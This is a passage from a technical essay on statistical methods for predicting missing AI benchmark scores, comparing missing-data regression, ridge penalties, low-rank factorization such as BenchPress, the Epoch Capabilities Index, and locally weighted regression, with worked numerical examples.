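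Bertsimas and colleagues let each missing input change the weights on the others by a fixed amount. This is exact for two inputs, where the coding weight is 0.895 and falls by 0.095 when debugging is missing. With d inputs, the method requires d + d² coefficients, or 17,556 for the 132 possible inputs in BenchPress. They also propose splitting the training set repeatedly according to whether a particular input is missing, as a decision tree does, so that similar patterns of missing inputs share one regression. In their experiments, these methods did about as well as standard ones when data were MAR. When data were not MAR, they improved accuracy by up to 10% on synthetic data and 2% on real data.

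Any such method is limited in what it can achieve. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* analyzes a predictor that fits a regression only to patterns that make up more than d/n of the training examples, and predicts zero for the rest. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its excess error is at most a sum to which each pattern contributes its frequency or d/n, whichever is smaller.

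For example, with five inputs, 84 training models, and three common patterns that cover 95% of the models, the sum is at most 3 × 5/84 + 0.05, or about 0.23. Without the cutoff, the corresponding figure for all 32 possible patterns is 32 × 5/84, or about 1.9. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form, with 1/n in place of d/n, so no method can improve on the cutoff method by more than a factor of about d in the worst case. Assuming the data are MAR does not lower this bound, although it makes means and correlations easier to estimate.

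The same paper gives an example that resembles a score matrix pooled from leaderboards. Several hospitals merge their records, each hospital measures a fixed set of variables, and measurements occasionally fail. The bound grows with the number of hospitals and the failure rate, rather than with the overall share of missing values. With two hospitals that each measure half of the variables and a failure rate of 1%, the bound is 25 times better than if half of all values were missing independently. A matrix built from two leaderboards with fixed test suites should likewise be easier to work with than an equally sparse one built from release announcements.

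BenchPress is close to the worst case for this approach. With 132 inputs and at most 83 training models, d/n is greater than 1, so no pattern of missing scores is common enough to get its own regression. The cutoff method would predict the average for every model.

### One set of correlations for every pattern

The lower bound allows the relation between the inputs and the target to differ between patterns of missing scores. If scores are missing for reasons unrelated to their values, a single correlation matrix R applies to every model. The conditional-mean formula assumes this and uses the rows and columns of R for the scores a model has to compute weights for that model's pattern. For BenchPress, the formula needs 8,778 correlations, which is a lot to estimate from 2,604 scores but far fewer than the number of coefficients in separate regressions.

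Ayme and Khellaf give a rate for a modified version of the pairwise method. Its excess error for a new pattern shrinks in proportion to √(d²/n), so it takes four times as many models to halve the error, or to keep the same accuracy with twice as many inputs. With 132 inputs (d) and about a hundred models (n), d²/n is in the hundreds, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With five inputs, d²/n is about 0.25. Using only a few well-covered benchmarks as inputs can therefore be better than using every known score, even though the extra scores contain some information.

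The weak point is the MCAR assumption. Ayme and Khellaf are pessimistic about relaxing it, and suggest that when it fails, the only robust option appears to be for each hospital to train on its own data. For a score matrix, this would mean fitting a separate regression for each pattern of missing scores, but most patterns probably occur only once. The practical choice is therefore to share correlations across patterns and accept some bias, or to model why scores are missing.

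### Filling gaps with the average

Filling gaps with the average and then refitting the weights to the completed table is less crude than keeping the old ones. Ayme, Boyer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models* that this approach acts like a ridge penalty.

To see why, suppose that each standardized input is present with probability ρ, independently of the other inputs and of all scores. Filling the gaps with zeros multiplies each input's variance by ρ, because only that share of its values remains. It also multiplies each input's covariance with the target by ρ. But it multiplies the covariance between two inputs by ρ², because both must be present to contribute. The equation for the coding weight in the earlier example becomes

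ρw₁ + 0.9ρ²w₂ = 0.8ρ,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the filled-in scores. Dividing by ρ and writing b₁ for ρw₁ and b₂ for ρw₂ gives

(1/ρ)b₁ + 0.9b₂ = 0.8.

This is the ridge equation, with 1 + λ = 1/ρ, or λ = (1 − ρ)/ρ. If a third of the scores are missing, λ is 0.5, so b₁ and b₂ are 0.396 and 0.229 as before. The weights on the filled-in scores are 1.5 times as large, 0.594 and 0.344, to make up for the missing inputs. The expected squared error is 0.523, compared with 0.464 when each pattern of missing scores has its own correct weights.

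With many similar inputs, zero-filling adds almost no error because the observed scores can stand in for the missing ones. Ayme and colleagues give an extreme example in which every input equals the target and half of all inputs are missing. Putting all the weight on one input gives an expected squared error of 0.5. Giving each of d inputs a weight of 2/d reduces the error to 1/d, which is 0.05 for 20 inputs. More generally, if the inputs depend on r equally strong underlying dimensions, zero-filling loses at most λr/d of the variance that the complete data would explain.

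### Whether this holds for about a hundred rows

Ayme and colleagues find that zero-filling is benign when d is much larger than √n. BenchPress appears to meet this condition, since 132 inputs is far more than √83, or about 9. It has scores in 23.3% of its cells, so the implied penalty is about 3.3. Ayme and colleagues compare this penalty with d/n, a common theoretical choice for ridge regression. An average benchmark in the matrix has about 20 scores to train on, so d/n is about 6.6, twice the implied penalty. For a benchmark with scores for all 83 other models, d/n would be 1.6 and the implied penalty would be too strong.

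The inputs also overlap a lot. In Smola's pooled matrix, eight principal components account for 90% of the variance. If BenchPress had eight equally strong dimensions, the bound on the loss would be 3.3 × 8/132, or about 20% of the explainable variance. A loss of that size is substantial but tolerable, and probably matters less than the error from fitting weights to 20 examples.

The assumptions about the gaps are much harder to defend. The simple formula for λ requires every benchmark to have the same coverage and every gap to be independent. Ayme and colleagues extend the result to unequal and correlated gaps, as long as they are still MCAR, but the penalty in the bound can be much larger. If five benchmarks each have 50% coverage and always appear or disappear together, the penalty is 5, compared with 1 if their gaps were independent. Developers create this kind of gap when they report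 or omit a suite of related benchmarks as a whole, and the benchmarks in a missing suite cannot stand in for one another.

Uneven coverage across models causes a more visible problem. In the earlier example of 20 identical inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, a model whose true standardized score on everything is 2 gets a correct prediction of 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 if 10 of its scores are known. The prediction falls to 0.8 with only 4 known scores and rises to 3.2 with 16, even though the model's ability is the same. The conditional-mean formula with a small penalty would predict almost exactly 2 in all three cases.

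Zero-filling treats missing results as average, so it will tend to underpredict the scores of new frontier models, which often have few published scores and well above average ability. With few inputs, it also loses the advantage it has in high dimensions. In simulations with eight inputs, *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* found that filling gaps with constants did poorly under MCAR, MAR and MNAR. For a matrix with about a hundred rows, zero-filling is a useful baseline, but the theorem is not a good reason to prefer it to weights that adapt to each model's known scores.

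### Choosing λ

Ayme and Khellaf bound the excess error of ridge regression after any method of filling gaps that doesn't depend on the order of the rows. The excess error is at most a bias term, which grows with λ, plus 8M²/n times the effective dimension, which shrinks as λ grows. Here M is the largest possible size of the target score, and the effective dimension is the sum of e/(e + λ) over the eigenvalues e of the completed inputs' covariance matrix. Directions in which the inputs vary a lot relative to λ count almost fully towards this sum, and those in which they hardly vary count very little.

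In the coding example with complete data, the eigenvalues are 1.9, for the sum of the two scores, and 0.1, for their difference. The effective dimension falls from 2 without a penalty to 1.45 at λ = 0.1 and 0.96 at λ = 0.5. The penalty mostly suppresses the difference between coding and debugging, the source of the instability in the unpenalized weights.

The bound is too loose to use for choosing λ. With 20 training examples, standardized scores between −3 and 3, and λ = 0.1, its second term is about 5, which is five times the target's variance. The d/n rule gives a rough scale for λ. With 20 examples, it gives 0.25 for 5 inputs and 2 for 40 inputs. The penalty should be stronger when there are more inputs or fewer training examples.

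Smola's tests of shrunken correlations also provide evidence about λ. Multiplying every correlation by 1 − α gives the same weights as a ridge penalty of α/(1 − α). With the usual 0.01 included, shrinking by 10% or 30% corresponds to a λ of about 0.12 or 0.44. On BenchPress, R² rose from 0.053 to 0.105 with 10% shrinkage and 0.153 with 30%, though not significantly. On the MMLU matrix, which has 5,452 models and no gaps, shrinking by 30% lowered R² from 0.919 to 0.882. The right penalty depends on how well the matrix determines the correlations, so a value that suits one matrix may be poor for another.

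A practical way to choose λ is to hide some known scores, recompute the averages and correlations without them, and see which of several values, for example 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, predicts them best. The hidden scores should leave gaps like those in the intended use, because a λ chosen for models with 40 known scores may not suit a new model with five. Using one λ for the whole table is also safer than choosing one per benchmark, because 20 scores in a column are too few to choose a penalty reliably.

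An explicit ridge penalty λ needs adjusting when missing scores are filled with zeros, because the zeros already act as a penalty and λ adds to it. Under Ayme and Khellaf's model of random gaps, with a share τ of inputs present, the bias is no larger than that of ridge regression on complete data with a penalty of λ/τ² + (1 − τ)/τ. With half the inputs present and λ = 0.5, that complete-data penalty is 3.

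A score can also be noisier than the rest of its column, for example because the target model answered only some of the questions. Smola handles this by adding the extra noise variance to that benchmark's diagonal entry in R. If the coding score in the example has extra noise with a variance of 0.25 and there is no general penalty, the weight on coding falls from 0.895 to 0.386 and the weight on debugging rises from −0.105 to 0.352.

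## Filling the whole score matrix with a few hidden factors

The conditional-mean formula needs a correlation for every pair of benchmarks. A low-rank model needs fewer quantities because it computes every score from a few hidden numbers, or factors, for each AI model and each benchmark. The rank is the number of factors. A rank-2 fit to the BenchPress matrix uses two numbers for each of the 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks, or 434 in all. Four of these are redundant, since rotating or rescaling the factors leaves every prediction unchanged. The fit therefore has to estimate 430 quantities from 2,604 scores, compared with 8,778 correlations for the conditional-mean formula.

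Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used an earlier version of this idea in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They summarized each model by a few capability measures, computed from a fixed set of standard benchmarks, and fitted a separate predictor for each further task. Their tables were nearly complete, with under 5% of scores missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied this method to their own sparse matrix. Its median absolute error was 5.94 points when they used the eight best-covered benchmarks as the fixed set, and 12.17 when they filled in the whole matrix first. BenchPress, which accepts any combination of known scores, had an error of 4.63. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that the older method is better suited to predicting a model much stronger than any in the table.

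### How BenchPress works

BenchPress first replaces each percentage score s with its logit, log(s/(100 − s)), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 on this scale, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The larger increase is appropriate because a model at 90% has to eliminate half of its remaining errors to reach 95%. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 would become infinite, so BenchPress moves them slightly inward. It leaves ratings that are not percentages, such as Chatbot Arena's, unchanged.

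The second step standardizes each column, using only the scores available for training. Let x be the standardized score of model m on benchmark b. The third step splits x into simple averages and a correction:

x ≈ overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u·v

The model offset is the model's average minus the overall average, and the benchmark offset is defined in the same way. The correction u·v multiplies the model's two hidden numbers, u, by the benchmark's two hidden numbers, v, and adds the products. BenchPress chooses all the u and v to minimize

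Σ (x − averages − u·v)² + λ(Σ|u|² + Σ|v|²), with λ = 0.1.

The first sum covers the observed cells, and the other two cover all models and all benchmarks.

Standardization gives every column an average of zero, so the overall average and the benchmark offsets are also zero. The starting prediction is therefore the model's average standardized score, and u·v describes how the model's scores on individual benchmarks depart from that average.

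Minimizing over u and v together is hard, but if the v are fixed, each model's u is the solution of a small ridge regression of that model's residuals on the v of the benchmarks it has taken. With the u fixed, each benchmark's v comes from a similar regression. Alternating least squares (ALS) repeats these two steps until the values barely change. The result can depend on the random starting values, so BenchPress averages ten runs.

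The last step undoes the standardization and converts the logit back to a percentage.

Here is an invented example with one factor instead of two. A model has standardized scores of 1.5 in coding, 1.3 in debugging, 0.7 in maths and 0.5 in science. Its average is 1.0, so the residuals are 0.5, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.5. Suppose the benchmarks' hidden numbers are 0.5 for coding and debugging and −0.5 for maths and science. The ridge solution for the model is

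u = Σ(v × residual) / (Σv² + λ) = 0.8/1.1 = 0.73.

If web tasks have a hidden number of 0.6, the predicted standardized score is 1.0 + 0.73 × 0.6 = 1.44. If web-task logits have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this converts to a score of 81%. The model's average alone would give 73%.

### Where it shrinks

The penalty pulls the correction toward zero, and so pulls each prediction toward the model's own average. In the example, λ = 0.1 reduces u from 0.8 to 0.73, which is 91% of its unpenalized value. If only the coding and maths scores were known, u would keep 83% of that value. With 31 known scores (the average for a model in the BenchPress matrix), it would keep 99% if the hidden numbers were the same size. Likewise, the penalty shrinks a benchmark's hidden numbers more when few models have taken it. For a well-tested model, the restriction to two factors limits overfitting much more than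 the penalty does.

The model offset has no penalty. If a new model has a single known score, two standard deviations above average, its offset is 2 and its residual is zero. BenchPress then predicts 2 on every other benchmark, whereas the conditional-mean formula would predict 1.6 for a benchmark with a correlation of 0.8. This avoids pulling an exceptional model's predictions toward the average, but it carries all the noise in that one score into every prediction.

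The offset also depends on which benchmarks a model has taken. Suppose only frontier models have taken a hard new benchmark. A typical frontier model then has a standardized score near zero on it, but might score 1.5 on an older benchmark that weak models have taken too. If the model's developer reports mainly new benchmarks, the model's offset will be too low, and the two-factor correction has to make up the difference.

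### Soft-Impute

Soft-Impute, which Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani published in 2010, shrinks the factors directly. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which expresses a complete table as a sum of one-factor patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Soft-Impute fills the gaps with provisional values, decomposes the table, subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value and sets any that would become negative to zero. It then rebuilds the table, keeps the new values only in the cells that were originally empty, and repeats.

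For example, subtracting 2 and setting negative results to zero turns singular values of 10, 4, 1.5 and 0.8 into 8, 2, 0 and 0. The two weak patterns, which could easily be noise, disappear, and the strong ones shrink. The version that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested keeps the two largest singular values unchanged and sets the rest to zero, giving 10, 4, 0 and 0.

BenchPress's penalty is closely related to the original method. A one-factor pattern has strength, or singular value, s = |u||v|, and for a given s, |u|² + |v|² is at least 2s. Penalizing u and v therefore amounts to adding a penalty of 2λs. In a table with no gaps, minimizing (s₀ − s)² + 2λs gives s = s₀ − λ, so the penalty subtracts λ from each singular value, as Soft-Impute does.

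### Seven transforms and twelve methods

Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined twelve prediction methods with seven ways of transforming scores. They repeatedly hid a random part of each model's known scores, chose each method's settings on separate validation cells, and made about 20,000 test predictions per combination. The table shows all twelve methods with the logit transform. The error is the median gap between the predicted and true scores, as a percentage of the true score.

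| Method | Basis of the prediction | Median percentage error | Cells predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-model regressions | Lines fitted to correlated models | 7.75% | 72% |
| **BenchPress (ALS with offsets)** | **Averages plus two factors** | **7.77%** | **100%** |
| Per-benchmark regressions | Lines fitted to correlated benchmarks | 7.95% | 79% |
| Soft-Impute without the subtraction | Two largest singular values | 8.49% | 100% |
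| Nearest models | Average of similar models | 9.40% | 100% |
| Neural network | Two-layer network | 9.65% | 100% |
| Non-negative factorization | Factors that cannot be negative | 10.12% | 100% |
| Nuclear norm | Penalty on all singular values | 10.97% | 100% |
| Nearest benchmarks | Average of correlated benchmarks | 11.15% | 100% |
| Model mean | The model's average | 11.83% | 100% |
| Probabilistic matrix factorization | Factors without offsets | 13.07% | 100% |
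| Benchmark mean | The benchmark's average | 15.56% | 100% |

BenchPress has a median absolute error of 4.63 score points, compared with 4.69 for both kinds of regression. The regressions leave a cell blank when too few scores overlap, and those cells are probably harder to predict than average, so BenchPress's true lead may be larger. Predicting the benchmark's average gives an error of 10.04 points, and the model-mean baseline gives 8.19 on untransformed scores. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, the model-mean baseline equals BenchPress without its two-factor correction. With the logit transform, that correction reduces the percentage error from 11.83% to 7.77%.

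The choice of transform matters less. BenchPress's error would be 8.25% without a transform and 9.68% with a logarithm, the worst of the seven. The evidence for the logit is mixed, since Smola found no benefit from transforming scores before applying the ridge predictor.

The ranking depends partly on how carefully each method was tuned. Probabilistic matrix factorization minimizes almost the same objective as BenchPress, without the offsets, yet it did worse than the model mean. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched over its rank but don't list a search over its penalty. For the nuclear-norm method, they usually chose a penalty of 5, the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have done better.

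The result has held up on other data. In August 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the comparison on a larger matrix with 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 15% of its cells filled. BenchPress again had the lowest median absolute error, 4.43 points. They also built matrices from two other collections. On data from the HELM leaderboard, BenchPress's error was 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 when each benchmark's median was used as the prediction. On Every Eval Ever, the errors were 2.89 and 7.00.

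### Asking a language model for the score

A language model can also predict a hidden score directly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and five similar models' results on the target benchmark, then asked for a quick numerical estimate. When the prompt included the real names of the models and benchmarks, its median absolute error was 3.50 points, clearly better than BenchPress. Replacing the names with neutral labels raised the error to 4.70, slightly worse than BenchPress's 4.63.

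The hidden scores came from public sources, so some may have been in GPT-5.5's training data. Names also allow GPT-5.5 to make inferences, for instance that one model is a smaller version of another. This experiment cannot separate recall from inference, and only inference would help predict a score that nobody has measured. Testing on scores published after GPT-5.5's training data ends would be more informative. The result with neutral labels suggests that GPT-5.5 extracts about as much from the numbers as a two-factor model does, but it requires a separate query for each cell or batch of cells.

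### Are there really only two factors?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos call their matrix "effectively rank-2" and write that two numbers largely determine a model's scores. But their predictor uses three per model, because it adds the model offset to the two hidden factors.

They first tested different ranks using the SVD method without offsets. The error on hidden scores was lowest at rank 2, both with and without the logit transform. To check that this result didn't depend on having closely related models in the data, they then removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one's remaining scores from older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best on the logit scale, while ranks 1 to 3 were about equally good on raw scores.

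Their second piece of evidence comes from parts of the matrix with no missing scores. In each part, they measured how much of the variance the largest components explain. For comparison, the last column of this table gives the smallest share that the two largest components could explain in a part of that size.

| Models × benchmarks | First component | First two components | Minimum for two |
|---|---|---|---|
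| 42 × 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 11 × 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 7 × 10 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 6 × 13 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

The minimum is high because these tables are tiny. After subtracting column averages, six models can have at most five components, so the largest two must explain at least 40% of the variance even if the scores are random. The observed shares are far above these minimums, which is good evidence for one dominant factor. They are much weaker evidence on whether the full matrix has two factors or eight, because four benchmarks cannot represent 133 and seven models are too few to estimate several minor factors. The tables without gaps also overrepresent popular benchmarks that developers tend to report together.

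Explaining 90% of the variance can still leave an error of several points. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the remaining 10% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 15 × √0.1, or about 4.7 points.

The number of components differs in other tables. Smola finds that explaining 90% of the variance takes two components for the 57 subjects of MMLU, six for 56 text-embedding tasks, and eight for the pooled matrix of 114 benchmarks. The pooled matrix is the most like BenchPress, since it also combines many types of test. Among the earlier studies Zeng and Papailiopoulos review, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 tasks, while Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one factor that explained 85% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

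These findings are compatible because the rank that predicts best can differ from the number of real factors. Going from rank 2 to rank 3 adds 212 quantities to estimate in the BenchPress matrix. In ordinary regression, each extra coefficient adds about σ²/n to the average squared error, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of observations. By that rough guide, estimating a third factor adds 212/2,604, or about 8%, of the noise variance to the error. If the factor explains less than that, including it makes predictions worse, even if it is real. With twenty times as many scores for the same models and benchmarks, the threshold would fall to 0.4%, and the same factor could be worth including. The best rank is therefore a compromise between bias and variance, like the best ridge penalty.

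The factors do not necessarily correspond to separate abilities either. Suppose that coding and maths skills are uncorrelated among models of the same generation, and that each new generation improves at both by the same amount. If each skill varies nine times as much between generations as within one, measured by variance, the correlation across all models is 0.9, and one factor explains 95% of the variance, compared with only half within a single generation. The BenchPress matrix runs from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.5, so a strong general factor is to be expected. That factor is less helpful for choosing between two frontier models, which may differ mainly in the minor factors.

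Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret their first factor as general capability and their second as a contrast between long-context and coding tests on one side and web search and competition maths on the other. They based this interpretation on a matrix that they had already completed at rank 2, so a third factor could not have appeared.

### The one-factor Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the low-rank idea to its simplest form, with one hidden number per model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α is

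1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an index of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. On the logit scale, the formula becomes αC − αD, which is one factor plus a constant for each benchmark. The index therefore closely resembles BenchPress but has fewer hidden numbers.

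Epoch AI fits the index with Bayesian methods, which also give a range of plausible values for each capability. The fit starts by treating all capabilities within very wide limits as equally likely, so it does not pull exceptional models toward the average. It does shrink the slopes toward a common value, by an amount estimated from the data. A score near 0% or 100% reveals little about capability because the curve is almost flat there. The index therefore includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%.

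*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier version, fitted by least squares with a ridge penalty of 0.1 to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures measure fit to the training scores, so they probably overstate the model's accuracy on hidden scores.

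Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model can do, and some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A second factor could represent this kind of specialization. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that highly specialized models may get a low index despite being very capable in their field. The index is useful for comparing overall capability over time, but it is not enough on its own to predict a particular model's coding score.

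### A network trained on synthetic tables

BenchPress learns its factors from a single table. MatrixFormer, the pretrained predictor mentioned earlier, is a neural network with 78 million parameters that learned to fill gaps from over a million artificial tables. Some of these tables had a few strong factors and others had many weak ones, and each was missing between about 5% and 75% of its cells, in various patterns. Given a real table, the network passes information along rows and columns and outputs a probability distribution for each missing cell. The mean of that distribution is the prediction. This step doesn't require choosing a rank or a penalty, or changing the network's weights.

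*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* compares MatrixFormer with Smola's ridge predictor on models held out of the table, given each model's results on up to 15 selected benchmarks. The error measure is root mean squared error (RMSE), in units of each benchmark's standard deviation.

| Matrix | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Smola's ridge predictor |
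|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, earlier version | 33.8% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| Pooled leaderboards | 31.1% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 77.3% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

"BenchPress" in this table refers to a dataset, and neither error is from the BenchPress predictor. The two have not been compared under the same conditions here, and a root mean squared error cannot be compared directly with a median error in score points.

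On the BenchPress data, MatrixFormer's squared error is 41% lower than the ridge predictor's, but ridge is a weak baseline there because it did little better than predicting each benchmark's average. On the pooled matrix, part of the gap comes from one extreme score in one of the ten test groups. Without that group, the error is 0.602 for MatrixFormer and 0.637 for ridge. On MMLU, where scores from thousands of models make the correlations accurate, ridge has the lower error. Training on artificial tables seems to help most when the real table has too few scores to infer its structure from them alone.

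### Models with only one or two scores

Hidden factors add little when only one or two of a model's scores are known, because those scores give hardly any information about where the model departs from its average. Text about the model can supply some of the missing information. *STAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 285 vision-language models and 28 benchmarks. It used 194 models released before January 2025 as training data and hid 95% of the scores of 91 newer models, leaving an average of 1.4 scores per model.

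STAR retrieves documents about each model and benchmark, removes any benchmark scores from them, and converts the text into numerical features. A learned formula turns these features into adjustments to the hidden factors, so a model with almost no scores can still differ from the average. GPT-5.1 then compares the resulting prediction with the scores of related models and models of similar strength. It outputs a correction and a confidence between 0 and 1, and STAR multiplies the two and adds the result to the prediction.

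| Method | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|
| STAR | 8.75 |
| STAR without the language model's correction | 9.95 |
| Probabilistic matrix factorization | 12.82 |
| Average of the model's mean and the benchmark's mean | 12.93 |
| Regression | 13.01 |
| Average of all scores | 16.19 |
| Language model using descriptions only | 23.33 |

Ordinary factorization is barely better than averaging two means, as expected with so few scores. STAR is clearly better, but text accounts for only part of the gain. Wang and colleagues also report the average of RMSE and mean absolute error, which is 10.50 for the standard factorization and 7.22 for STAR. Their factorization without text features already reaches 9.00, so nearly half of the gain must come from other differences between the two implementations.

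STAR's headline improvement of 14.46% is over the factorization baseline, measured on a composite that subtracts the average error from an average ranking score. The regression baseline has a higher composite than the factorization baseline, and STAR improves on the regression baseline by 11.6%.

Text features can also make predictions worse. In another test, Wang and colleagues held out all models with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each input. Adding features learned from other models raised the average error from 9.81 to 10.64. The language model's correction then lowered it to 9.19.

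### Benchmarks that nobody has run

A factorization has no scores to fit when a benchmark's column is empty, but Park and colleagues' text-only approach can still make a prediction. In Wang and colleagues' comparison above, this approach had an RMSE of 23.33, worse than predicting the average of all scores for every cell. But the other methods had some scores on every benchmark in that comparison, so it does not show how the text-only approach compares with them when a column is empty.

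Wang and colleagues ran a separate test on empty columns, hiding every score in one category of benchmarks at a time. They again measured error as the average of RMSE and mean absolute error, in points.

| Hidden category | Factorization | With text features | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 42.08 | 46.59 | 13.01 |
| Reading text in images | 47.60 | 41.70 | 22.29 |
| Chinese | 42.16 | 39.36 | 14.51 |

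Text features alone barely help, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the language model's correction. Part of that improvement could again come from scores GPT-5.1 memorized in training. Most of the 285 models were released before January 2025, and many of their results were public before GPT-5.1's stated knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Wang and colleagues removed scores from the retrieved documents but could not remove them from GPT-5.1's training. GPT-5.1 would have no memorized scores for a truly new benchmark, so errors on one may be larger than 13 to 22 points.

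## Fitting to similar models: controlled overfitting

A low-rank model gives each benchmark one set of hidden numbers, which has to suit every AI model in the table, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.5. Another option is to fit a separate formula for each target model, giving more weight to the models that resemble it. This lowers bias because the formula only has to work for models similar to the target, but it raises variance because the formula depends on fewer models. Fakharian and colleagues call this approach controlled overfitting.

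### Soft Weighted Prediction

Their algorithm, Soft Weighted Prediction (SWP), makes a new fit for every target in four steps.

1. Measure the squared distance from the target to each training row, by adding up the squared differences between their input scores.
2. Divide every distance by the smallest one, so that the nearest row is at distance 1.
3. Give each row the weight exp(−distance/2ʷ).
4. Fit a linear formula by least squares, multiplying each row's squared error by its weight, and use that formula for this target only.

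The coefficients are b = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy, where X is the matrix of input scores, y contains the target benchmark's scores and W has the weights on its diagonal. As w grows, all the weights approach 1 and the fit approaches ordinary regression. As w falls, the nearest rows dominate the fit.

The older approach sorts the training rows into clusters and fits only to the target's cluster, which amounts to giving each row a weight of 0 or 1. Fakharian and colleagues call this uncontrolled overfitting because it discards most of the data and does badly on a target that fits none of the clusters. SWP keeps every row. Its coefficients may be poor estimates of the overall relation between benchmarks, but Fakharian and colleagues accept this because they only want to predict the target's score.

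Suppose four training models lie at squared distances of 1, 2, 4 and 9 from the target. To keep the arithmetic simple, we predict the target's coding score with a weighted average of their scores instead of a regression. The target's expected score is 70, the four models' expected scores are 69, 67, 64 and 56, and each observed score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| w | Weight on the nearest model | Effective number of rows | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
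|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| 0 | 71% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 42% | 3.1 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |
| No weighting | 25% | 4.0 | 36.0 | 2.3 | 38.3 |

The effective number of rows, or effective sample size, is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It is the number of equally weighted rows whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average. The variance in the table is the noise variance, 9, divided by this number. Here w = 0 gives the smallest error of the four settings, but if all four models had expected scores of 70, equal weights would be best.

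One drawback of dividing by the smallest distance is that you can't tell from the weights whether any model is close to the target. Distances of 100, 200, 400 and 900 would give exactly the same weights as those in the example. Another is that a single very similar model can take almost all the weight. If the nearest model were at 0.1 instead of 1, it would hold 99% of the weight at w = 2.

### Several inputs need a penalty

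A regression uses up its effective rows much faster than an average does. Suppose the only input is a maths score, and the four models score 1, 1.41, 2 and 3 standard deviations below the target, which gives the same squared distances as before. At w = 0, the weighted least-squares line predicts the target's coding score as about 2.62 times the nearest model's coding score, minus 1.08 times the second's and 0.54 times the third's. These large multipliers amplify noise, giving the prediction a variance of 75, compared with 5.1 for the weighted average and 16 for an unweighted line.

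With four training rows, three inputs and a constant give as many coefficients as rows, so the formula normally passes through all four scores exactly and the weights make no difference. With more inputs, XᵀWX has no inverse and least squares has no unique solution. An average BenchPress column has about 20 scores and 132 possible inputs, so plain SWP would fail there even before the weighting reduced the effective number of rows.

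The ridge penalty fixes this by changing the coefficients to (XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹XᵀWy. In the example, if the weights are scaled to sum to one, a penalty of 0.5 on the slope lowers the variance from 75 to 7.6. This penalty pulls the prediction toward the weighted average of the neighbors. Penalizing departures from the globally fitted coefficients would pull it toward the global formula instead. Stempfle and colleagues use a similar approach for separate missingness patterns.

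*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani, 2025) combines local and global fits using the lasso, a relative of ridge regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The method first trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the target column. It measures the similarity of two rows by the share of trees that sort them into the same final group, so differences on irrelevant inputs have little effect. For each row to be predicted, it then fits a lasso with the training rows weighted by their similarity to that row, using the same penalty each time. Finally, it averages the local and global predictions in a proportion chosen by cross-validation.

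Their weights are proportional to e raised to the similarity, which lies between 0 and 1. So the most similar row gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the least similar one, and the effective number of rows is at least 79% of the total. In the SWP example at w = 0, this ratio of weights is about 3,000.

This gentle version beat the global lasso on 11 of 12 public data sets, each with fewer than 5,000 rows, and was 0.4% worse on the other. On a data set of 205 cars with 25 inputs, where each training half had about as many rows as a score matrix, it cut squared error by 37%. Averaging the nearest neighbors raised the error there by 26% and did worse than the global lasso on six of the 12 sets. None of the data were AI benchmark scores, but the comparison suggests that a local fit to a small table should stay close to the global one.

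### Counting shared gaps as similarity

SWP needs a distance between rows, and two models with different scores missing have no complete set of inputs to compare. Fakharian and colleagues handle this with a clustering method called Missing-SCOP. For each pair of models it computes

D = q × (benchmarks that only one of them has) + (1 − q) × (squared score differences on shared benchmarks),

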